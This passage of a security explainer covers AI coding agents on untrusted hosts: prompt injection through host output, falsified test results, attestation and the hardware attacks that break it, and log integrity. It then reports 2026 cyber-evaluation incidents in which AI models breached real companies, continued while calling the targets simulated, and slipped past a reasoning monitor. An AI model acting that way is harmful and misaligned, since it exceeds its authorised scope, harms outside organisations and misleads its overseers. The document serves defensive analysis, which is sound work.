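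| No local tools in a remote session | The model reading or changing files on the laptop | Flaws in the editor or terminal, and tools that reach other servers |
| Approval for actions on another host | A command reaching `billing` unnoticed | A false reason that convinces the person who approves it |

When the whole harness runs on the host, as it does in Claude Desktop's SSH sessions, an attacker with root access can control the harness directly and doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. If the operator has made tools on their laptop available to the session, the attacker can call them. Checks on those tools therefore have to run on the laptop.

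For an approval to help, the prompt should name both the host that will run the command and the host whose output the agent just read. "Run `systemctl restart invoices` on `billing`" looks routine, but Ana might hesitate if the prompt added that the agent had just read output from `build`. She would then have a reason to check the claim on `billing` herself before approving, even though the prompt wouldn't prove that the output caused the request.

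*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends deciding on the actions before the agent reads any untrusted data. A planning model writes a complete list of steps, and another program carries them out. For the failed build, the steps might be to read the log, extract the error and report it to Ana. A notice in the log can't add a command on `billing`, because the plan has no such step.

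The attacker can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. If Ana asks the agent to install the latest tested version on `billing`, the plan may take the version number from `build`. The attacker can then choose an old version with a known flaw, and the agent will install it while following the plan exactly. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore add further limits, such as giving each step only the tool it needs and requiring human approval before changes to production.

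Another suggested defense is to have a second, "quarantined" model read untrusted text like logs. This model takes no part in planning and returns only information in a fixed format, such as an error code, so the planning model never receives the text itself. This makes it much harder for a compromised host to pass instructions to the planning model, though a false error code would still get through.

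CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), likewise keeps untrusted data from choosing the agent's actions. Jing and colleagues group it with other designs that enforce this separation through the system's structure rather than relying on a prompt that tells the model to ignore suspicious text. If the design works as intended, the agent can't act on the false notice even if it misleads the model.

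Such designs limit what the agent can do, because many coding tasks depend on what it finds. An agent may not know which file to open until it has read the error message, or what to change until it has read the file. A fixed plan can't cover every possibility. If the model writes a new plan after reading the raw output, it can complete more tasks, but the attacker can influence the new plan.

The lower plan scores in the PlanTwin tests give a rough idea of this loss, but the tests didn't cover finished code, and the loss could be much larger for debugging. Ana could use a fixed plan for releases to `billing`, where she knows the steps in advance, and let an agent with access only to `build` investigate failures more freely.

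## Checking what an untrusted host did

A host can return `1 passed` for a failing test. Its administrator only has to replace `pytest` with a one-line script that always prints this text. The model then reports that the fix works, and Ana may release broken code. Defences against injected instructions don't help, because the output is a false test result and contains no instructions.

Ana may want to know which machine replied, what software it runs, and whether this result came from the command she sent. SSH host keys only help identify the machine, and they do that imperfectly, because root on `build` can copy the private key to another machine, which would then pass the same check.

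### Programs sent to hostile hosts

In the 1990s, researchers studied a similar problem with "mobile agents", programs that moved from one computer to another while running and carried their data with them. For example, someone might send one to the computer that held a large database instead of downloading the database.

*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) gives the example of a program that compares air fares. It visits United's server, stores the fares it finds, and moves on to American's server. American could raise the stored United fares before the program compares them. United could change the number of seats to book from 2 to 100, so that the program fills American's cheap flight with unneeded bookings. The paper concludes that a program should make its critical decisions on a neutral host, and that the sender should cryptographically seal any data that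 doesn't change on the way.

Keeping an agent's harness on the operator's machine follows the advice about decisions. `build` runs one command at a time and can't alter what the agent learned from `billing`. Claude Desktop's SSH sessions lack this protection because the conversation and the harness are on the remote host.

Even when the harness runs on the user's own machine, any result the host returns can be false. Farmer and colleagues considered it impossible to ensure that a host runs a program correctly. Checking the result afterwards is normally impossible too, since a sender who already knew the answer wouldn't have sent the program. A checking tool on the host doesn't solve this, because the host's administrator could have altered it. Claude Desktop's status card has this weakness, since Claude Code reports its own sandbox status from the host.

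A sender can set traps by requesting results they already know. If Ana deliberately breaks a test and `build` still returns `1 passed`, she has caught the administrator cheating. But Farmer and colleagues expected clever cheaters to escape such traps for a long time by falsifying only the few results that matter to them.

Much of the research in the 1990s was about protecting hosts from visiting programs. In *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, Yee (1997) focused more on protecting the programs, and called the integrity of their computation "perhaps more critical" than its privacy. Integrity also matters more for a coding agent on a client's server, where the client already has the code and a false test result can do more harm than a leaked command.

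### Computing with encrypted functions

*Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (Sander and Tschudin, 1998) explores a purely mathematical way to keep a mobile program's computation private, at a time when most researchers believed this required tamper-resistant hardware. The sender encrypts a function f, and the host applies the encrypted function to its own input x. Only the sender can decrypt the result.

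Suppose Ana wants to apply a secret pricing formula, f(x) = ax + b, to a client's sales figure x. She uses an encryption scheme E in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum. She sends E(a) and E(b), and the client's computer calculates:

E(a)ˣ · E(b) = E(ax + b)

If a is 3, b is 7 and x is 5, Ana decrypts the result and gets 22. The client learns none of the numbers 3, 7 and 22. But the method doesn't guarantee that the client enters the true x. If the client enters 4 instead of 5, Ana gets 19 and doesn't notice anything wrong.

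Sander and Tschudin could encrypt polynomials, which are formulas built from additions and multiplications. Cryptographers have since found ways to compute any function on encrypted data, although these usually take much more computation. Shell commands still don't fit this approach. According to *Cryptographic security for mobile code*, it works only if the sender alone learns the result and the host learns nothing. `systemctl restart invoices` is useful only because it changes something on the host. Even `pytest` starts other programs and opens files through the host's operating system, which needs each request in unencrypted form.

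For programs that give the host some output, the paper proposes a third party that both sides trust to a small extent. It also mentions an older proposal to install tamper-proof hardware on every host. Many server processors now include hardware with a similar purpose.

### How remote attestation works

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory so that software outside the machine can't read or change it. This should keep out even the hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX.

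With remote attestation, such a machine can give a distant user signed evidence of the software it started with. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier checks it, and the relying party uses the verifier's answer to decide what to do. Suppose a client runs `build` as a confidential virtual machine, and Ana's gateway is the relying party:

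1. When `build` starts, the processor's trusted firmware calculates a fingerprint of its initial contents, called the launch measurement.
2. Ana's verifier sends `build` a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
3. `build`, the attester, requests a report from the firmware. The firmware signs the nonce, the measurement and its own version number with a key that should never leave the processor.
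4. The verifier checks the signature using a certificate from the manufacturer. It compares the measurement with the one Ana expects for the image she approved.
5. The verifier sends its result to the gateway. The gateway applies Ana's own rule, such as sending commands only to a machine that passed.

Ana can run the verifier on the same machine as her gateway. If the client ran it, she would have to trust the client's answer.

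If the hardware works as intended, Ana now knows that a genuine processor started `build` from her approved image and signed the report after she sent the nonce. This check could reveal a tampered sandbox image, which Anthropic says it can't detect in customers' self-hosted sandboxes.

The report doesn't show what has happened since `build` started. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may sign values it collected much earlier. If an intruder gains root access inside `build` on Tuesday and replaces `pytest`, Wednesday's report can still contain Monday's launch measurement. The client could also replace `pytest` if the image includes an administrator login, so Ana would have to approve an image without one.

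The attestation report also doesn't link `1 passed` to a particular command. Ana could add this link by including in the image an executor that creates a signing key at startup and puts the public half in the attestation report. The executor would then sign each command together with its output and a fresh nonce. This would fail if the agent's own commands could change the executor, read its key or replace `pytest`, so they would have to run under a separate account with few rights.

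Attestation may not show which machine the client is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar into attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let the client verify a legitimate server but divert the client's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. An operator should therefore also check a key that belongs to the particular machine.

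### Attacks on the hardware

To encrypt a lot of memory quickly, server processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext each time, and they don't check that the memory contains the latest value. An attacker who can reach the memory may therefore recognise repeated values or put an old value back.

In autumn 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks that use this weakness. All three need an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

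Battering RAM uses an interposer to connect two of the memory's address lines to ground after the server has started (Keysight, 2025). Two addresses then lead to the same place in memory, and the attacker can use one to read or replace data stored under the other. The interposer costs less than $50. The attack gave the researchers access to memory protected by SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program, and let them falsify attestation for AMD's virtual machines.

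WireTap observes encrypted data without changing it. According to Intel, the researchers built a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to the data they represent. Intel acknowledges that both attacks can be used against SGX attestation keys. WireTap's equipment costs about $1,000, according to Keysight. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the listening method to DDR5, the current type of memory. The processor produces a signature by looking up entries in a table, and its secret key determines which ones. The team recorded the ciphertext of every entry, recognised the entries the processor then used, and worked out the key. They did this on an Intel machine that the attestation system rated as fully up to date. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for this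 kind of setup.

Someone with the stolen key could sign a valid report for any software, even on a computer with no protection. In Ana's case, a client with such a key could run a fake `pytest` on an ordinary server and send her a valid report.

The manufacturers didn't promise a fix. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it doesn't plan to provide mitigations. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is the threat this technology is supposed to protect against. Chuang and colleagues explain the disagreement by pointing out that the manufacturers designed the hardware for data centres whose operators guard the machines, while many users bought it so that they wouldn't have to trust the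 operator.

How well attestation protects Ana depends mainly on who can physically open the server. It gives her little protection from a determined client if `build` stands in the client's office, but a client who rents it from a large cloud company can't easily install an interposer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) makes the same point about guarded data centres, and adds that properly fixing the encryption requires new hardware.

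Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from particular processors in places known to be secure. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which an organisation vouches only for devices it owns. This helps a company with its own servers, but it wouldn't let Ana trust a machine that only the client can inspect.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another attack on DDR5. An interposer built from $159 of parts makes the memory discard a write without the processor detecting it. On Intel TDX, this lets an attacker overwrite the launch measurement of a virtual machine they control. The genuine processor then signs the false measurement, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key. The researchers say that installing the interposer takes minutes and that the rest of the attack runs in software. Intel and AMD again replied that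 the attack is outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Guarding the building doesn't stop attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret that AMD's EPYC Milan processors use to derive their attestation keys. With this secret, an attacker could presumably sign a report for a newer firmware version than the one installed.

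*Mior* (2026) redirects memory traffic during startup so the processor's security checks pass even though important protections are not set. The attacker can then change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge valid attestation reports. A second attack, *SKYFALL*, can read the virtual machines' data. Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that both attacks need control of the hypervisor, and that Mior also needs control of the BIOS, the software that starts the server.

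| Attack | What the attacker needs | Effect on attestation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Interposer on DDR4 | Can expose SGX keys and falsify AMD attestation |
| WireTap | Interposer on DDR4 | Can expose SGX keys |
| TEE.fail | Interposer on DDR5 | Exposes keys for Intel SGX and TDX |
| DDRop | Interposer on DDR5 | Makes an Intel processor sign a false measurement |
| EPYC Milan attack | Software only | Exposes the secret behind the keys |
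| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Forges valid AMD reports |
| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | No forgery reported, but reads protected data |

A host's administrator normally controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, so the administrator Ana wants to check would be well placed to use Mior on vulnerable hardware. Attestation still makes cheating harder and can catch mistakes such as an outdated image, but on its own it is weak evidence of what the host ran if the administrator is willing to attack the hardware.

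### Running the command again elsewhere

Ana can also repeat some commands on a second server that she trusts. Suppose the agent runs 500 commands on `build`, the client's administrator falsifies 5% of the results at random, and Ana's harness rechecks 10% at random. Each result then has a 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 chance of being both false and rechecked. The chance of catching at least one false result is:

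1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.10)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

So Ana has about a 92% chance of discovering the fraud if she runs an average of 50 extra commands. But she will typically catch only two or three of about 25 false results, so after the first discovery she has to treat all 500 results as suspect.

The odds are much worse if the administrator cheats rarely:

| False results among the 500 | Chance of catching at least one with 10% rechecked | With 50% rechecked |
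| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% |
| 25 | 93% | Over 99.9% |

(The last row gives 93% because it assumes exactly 25 false results, whereas the formula lets the number vary.)

Random rechecks therefore work well against an administrator who often skips tests to save computing time. But someone who wants Ana to release one faulty version needs only one false `1 passed`, which random rechecks miss nine times out of ten. Ana should always recheck results that lead to something she can't easily undo, such as a release to `billing`, and randomly recheck the rest.

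The calculation assumes that the harness decides independently whether to recheck each command and that the administrator can't predict the decision. The harness should therefore decide after it receives the result. If it decided first and sent the command to both servers, an administrator who could watch the second server's traffic could see which commands were being rechecked and return honest results only for those.

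The commands also have to be repeatable. Two runs of `pytest` on an honest host may report different times, so the harness should compare exit codes and the names of failed tests instead of the full output. Some tests also fail at random. If 1% of results from an honest host differ on a second run, 50 rechecks have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Running a disputed command a few more times would help Ana tell an unreliable test from a false result.

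Commands that change data take more preparation to recheck. To recheck the migration from euros to cents, Ana would need a copy of the database from before the migration. She can't recheck some other commands at all. If the agent reads `build.log`, only `build` has the original, so rerunning the command on a second server wouldn't show whether someone had edited the log.

Finally, the second server must be trustworthy and have the right files. If it copies the source code or Python packages from `build`, it may rerun a test that the administrator has already altered, so Ana should supply both from her own repository. A second server doesn't help if the client's rules forbid moving the code off `build`.

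Ana may not need to recheck most of the commands. If the agent's job is to fix the rounding error, she can copy the finished change to her own server, read it and run the full tests there once. False results from the untrusted host may have wasted the agent's time, but they can't make a failing test pass on her server. This doesn't work for an investigation, which produces findings rather than a change she can test.

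### What logs can show after a dispute

Suppose the folder `/srv/invoices/data` disappears from `build`. The client produces a log in which the agent's account runs `rm -r /srv/invoices/data` at 14:02. The log from Ana's harness shows only `./cleanup.sh` at that time. Both logs may be accurate, because the script could have run that `rm` command. But the client could also have added the `rm` line to its log, or Ana could have removed a line from hers.

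| | Log kept by the harness | Log kept on the host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request | The command and the conversation that led to it | The command as it arrived |
| The result | The exact text the harness received | Whatever output the administrator chose to record |
| The command's effects | Only what appears in the returned text | Possibly the programs it started and the files it changed |
| Who can alter the log | The operator, or the vendor if it runs the harness | The host administrator, or an intruder with root access |

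When nobody is cheating, the host's log is often more useful than the harness's for finding out what went wrong, because it can record each program that `./cleanup.sh` started, while the harness's log shows only one command. If the administrator is under suspicion, Ana herself has more reason to trust the harness's log, because the administrator can't edit it from `build`. It may not convince a court or an insurer, since Ana could have edited it.

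A recording of the SSH traffic also doesn't prove what the host did, because both ends share the keys that protect the connection and either could forge a convincing recording. The client can keep the signature from Ana's login as evidence that her key opened the session, but that signature doesn't cover the commands that followed.

Signatures on individual messages would give both sides better evidence. The harness could sign every command, and the executor could sign every output together with its command. The client could then prove that Ana's key had approved `rm`, and Ana could prove that the client's executor had returned `1 passed`. Her proof wouldn't show that the test had passed, but if a recheck contradicted the result, the client couldn't claim that Ana had invented the output. An intruder with root access on `build` might have used the executor's key, so the signature ties the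 result to that machine but doesn't prove that the client meant to cheat.

Either side could still leave an inconvenient message out of the log. Numbering each entry and including a cryptographic hash of the previous one would reveal gaps. Sending the latest hash to an independent party every few minutes would stop either side from later rewriting the whole log without detection.

A simpler precaution is to copy the host's log to another machine as the host writes it. An intruder who gains root access at 14:00 can then falsify later entries but can't erase the earlier ones, which may show how they got in. The copy has to go to a machine that the host's administrator doesn't control.

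Where the harness runs affects how independent its log is. In Managed Agents, Anthropic keeps the session log, so neither Ana nor the client can rewrite it, although Anthropic has its own interest in a dispute about Claude's behaviour. With Claude Desktop over SSH, the laptop and the host each keep a transcript. Both depend on what Claude Code reports from the host, so a match between them is weak evidence that the administrator hasn't tampered with it.

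## Tests on a partner's machines: the breaches disclosed in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic searched old transcripts of its security tests and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The tests used environments built by Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to assess new models for security risks before release. OpenAI, Meta and Google have since confirmed similar breaches in Irregular's tests. In each case, the model had internet access it wasn't supposed to have.

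Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional setting. Anthropic ran them without some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do, so keeping the exercises harmless depended mainly on the network being closed. With a connection to the internet, the developers' models gained unauthorised access to real systems and in some cases took credentials or data.

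On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach differed from the ones in Irregular's tests, where the connection was already open.

### Who controlled what

The most detailed accounts of the set-up are Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. They leave some gaps:

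| Part | What the two companies have published |
| --- | --- |
| Model weights | Presumably at Anthropic, whose later rules for partners assume that a test environment reaches the model over the network |
| Harness | Neither company says who ran it |
| Execution host | In Irregular's environment or connected to it |
| Network settings | Part of that environment, but neither company says who turned on internet access |
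| Logs | Anthropic had the transcripts, and says both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly |

Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a "misunderstanding" with its partner, Irregular. Anthropic also writes that neither company knew about the faulty setting, and Irregular describes the access as unintentional, so "misunderstanding" probably doesn't mean that Irregular left the connection on deliberately without Anthropic realising. Anthropic publishes who is responsible for what in self-hosted sandboxes, but neither company has published this for these tests.

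Much less is public about the other developers' tests. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in its statement of 5 August, which Willison (2026) quotes from CNN's report. OpenAI also described a misconfigured environment, along with a fictional target whose name matched a real domain. Irregular doesn't say in its report where any of the developers' harnesses ran or who could read their logs.

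### Months before anyone noticed

| Developer | Time of the test | Discovery | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July, in a review of transcripts | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January 2026 | August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review | September |
| OpenAI | Not established | By late July, when Irregular says it told the affected developers | Early August |
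| Meta | Not established | By late July, on the same account | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google | May 2026 | By late July, on the same account | 18 September, after a press report |

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to begin its review on 23 July. By the next day it had found all three cases in its own transcripts, where some of the evidence had been for three months or more. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

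Irregular, which had set up the environment, learned of the problem from a customer, Anthropic. Irregular says it told the other affected developers in late July, so they may also have depended on Anthropic's review to find out. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed its own, unrelated breach, all of these cases might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic explains in its September assessment that it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. The company discovered the gap while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

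Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which helps explain why spot checks missed them. But Irregular normally runs thousands of simulations for each assessment, often within two or three days, and so many runs make even a rare failure likely. If each run independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident, 10,000 runs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

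Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported its case. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought an announcement was unnecessary because its safety checks had worked and Gemini had stopped itself each time. But Gemini had entered three companies' systems before it stopped. Google says it made sure the companies knew.

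### Irregular's configuration error

Irregular's own report is good evidence for blaming the test partner. The company acknowledges that it made internet access available by mistake and that, through "human oversight", its engineers gave a fictional company a name that matched a real domain. Four competing developers had the same problem with this one partner, which also suggests a fault on the partner's side.

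The name alone needn't have caused a breach, because Irregular's instructions also gave the model the target's internal addresses. But according to Anthropic, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target in the runs where it attacked the company with the matching name. It then found the real company over the internet. The attack went to the wrong place because the target was hard to reach, the name was ambiguous and the network was open, much as OpenClaw can run a command on the wrong node.

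Irregular says all the public disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which originated in a single evaluation scenario. This doesn't fit Anthropic's report, in which the first three incidents each involved a different scenario and only one involved the matching name. A shared networking error could still explain all the incidents, but correcting one scenario wouldn't fix it.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, makes a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He points out that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also notes that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, a domain too obscure to find, and the risk that someone registers a domain after the test is written. Repeatedly rechecking names, one of Irregular's proposed remedies,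 would solve only the last.

Irregular hasn't published the total number of incidents. Before its report came out, it declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google's case became public about six weeks later.

### What the developers didn't check

The developers had chosen the partner, supplied the models and agreed to test them with reduced safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have checked the network connections before the tests and monitored the runs as they happened. Trying to open a public web page from the test machine would probably have revealed the open connection.

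Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic also found misconfigurations in its own sandboxes, and its models had used them. None led to a breach of outside systems, but the finding suggests that the problem was not limited to one partner. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to repairs but does not settle who was legally at fault.

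In an August letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked similar questions about Meta's own containment, its detection of unusual behaviour, and how it authorised testing with reduced safeguards. The letter raises concerns but doesn't show that Meta failed in any of these areas. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

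### When the target looked real

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers want. Claude's prompts had stated that there was no internet access, and Claude had repeatedly described the real systems as part of a simulation.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were too willing to risk harm to complete the task. It regrets drawing such strong conclusions from what Claude said it believed.

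The main evidence comes from resampling. Anthropic restarted a model from a particular point in the transcript, sometimes changed what it saw there, and compared its next actions with the original ones:

| Model | What happened in the test | What Anthropic found by resampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Continued, saying the environment was simulated | Clearer signs of a real system made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
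| Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | Attacked much less often when it saw signs that it had no authorisation |
| Internal research model | Stopped once it realised that the target was real | Continued in most of the repeated runs |

The last result suggests that a model stopping once is weak evidence that it would stop again. This also applies to Gemini, although it has a better record, having stopped in all three known cases. Google didn't consider its case a sign of misalignment.

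Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Their 30% rate may therefore not predict what they would do on a real network.

Irregular argues that the incident with the matching name shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That may be true of the models' abilities, but in Anthropic's tests, models differed clearly in whether they stopped.

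These findings don't clear Irregular or Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But it is unusual for a developer to revise its account in a way that makes its own product look worse, which makes the new account more credible. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. The report on Anthropic that METR published in November is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

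### Anthropic's new rules for partners

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. By 31 August it had resumed both internal and external ones. It asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, several of which address specific faults in the earlier tests:

| Earlier fault | New practice |
| --- | --- |
| Internet access was open without anyone knowing | Allow no internet by default, permit only the connection to the model, and verify this before every evaluation |
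| Claude couldn't reach its intended target | Confirm beforehand that the challenge can be solved |
| The prompt didn't limit where Claude could search | State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries |
| Nobody stopped the runs as they happened | Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves the permitted scope |

Partners also have to keep the model's API keys outside the test environment and, before the evaluation begins, have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision. If a test requires internet access, Anthropic will work with the partner to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its scope.

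Anthropic wants prompts to contain instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that whatever it can reach must be simulated.

Anthropic also built a program that blocks suspicious tool calls in its own evaluations before they run. In Anthropic's tests, it reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A record of network connections would help because it doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

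### Changes at Irregular and in government guidance

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and says it is expanding its manual reviews. It plans to agree in writing with customers on each test's set-up and assumptions, and to recheck fictional names before each run. It has also promised a white paper on safe testing. Woodward objects that Irregular's report gives no deadlines, names nobody responsible for the changes, and offers outsiders no way to verify them.

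In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its own tests had used internet access it deliberately gave them to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

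On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for developers and testers. They cover incidents in which an agent's uninstructed actions break explicit or implicit limits. Including implicit limits matters because Anthropic hadn't written down where Claude could search. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network destinations and a monitored gateway for the necessary traffic. They also recommend that operators check that the network limits, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting agents after an incident. Australia's government has published its own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

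Parnes (2026), a security executive, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the American guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, but they are voluntary, so an organisation whose systems a model has entered may still depend on the developer or tester to tell it.

Contracts could close part of this gap. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that these contracts usually cover the test but not the infrastructure it runs on. If a tester finds a faulty setting three months later, the customer should be able to learn whether its runs were affected. That requires a record of which version and configuration each test used, who approved it, and what changed afterwards. With such records, Irregular could have identified every customer's affected runs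 as soon as Anthropic reported the open connection. Anthropic hasn't said whether its new practices for partners are part of its contracts.
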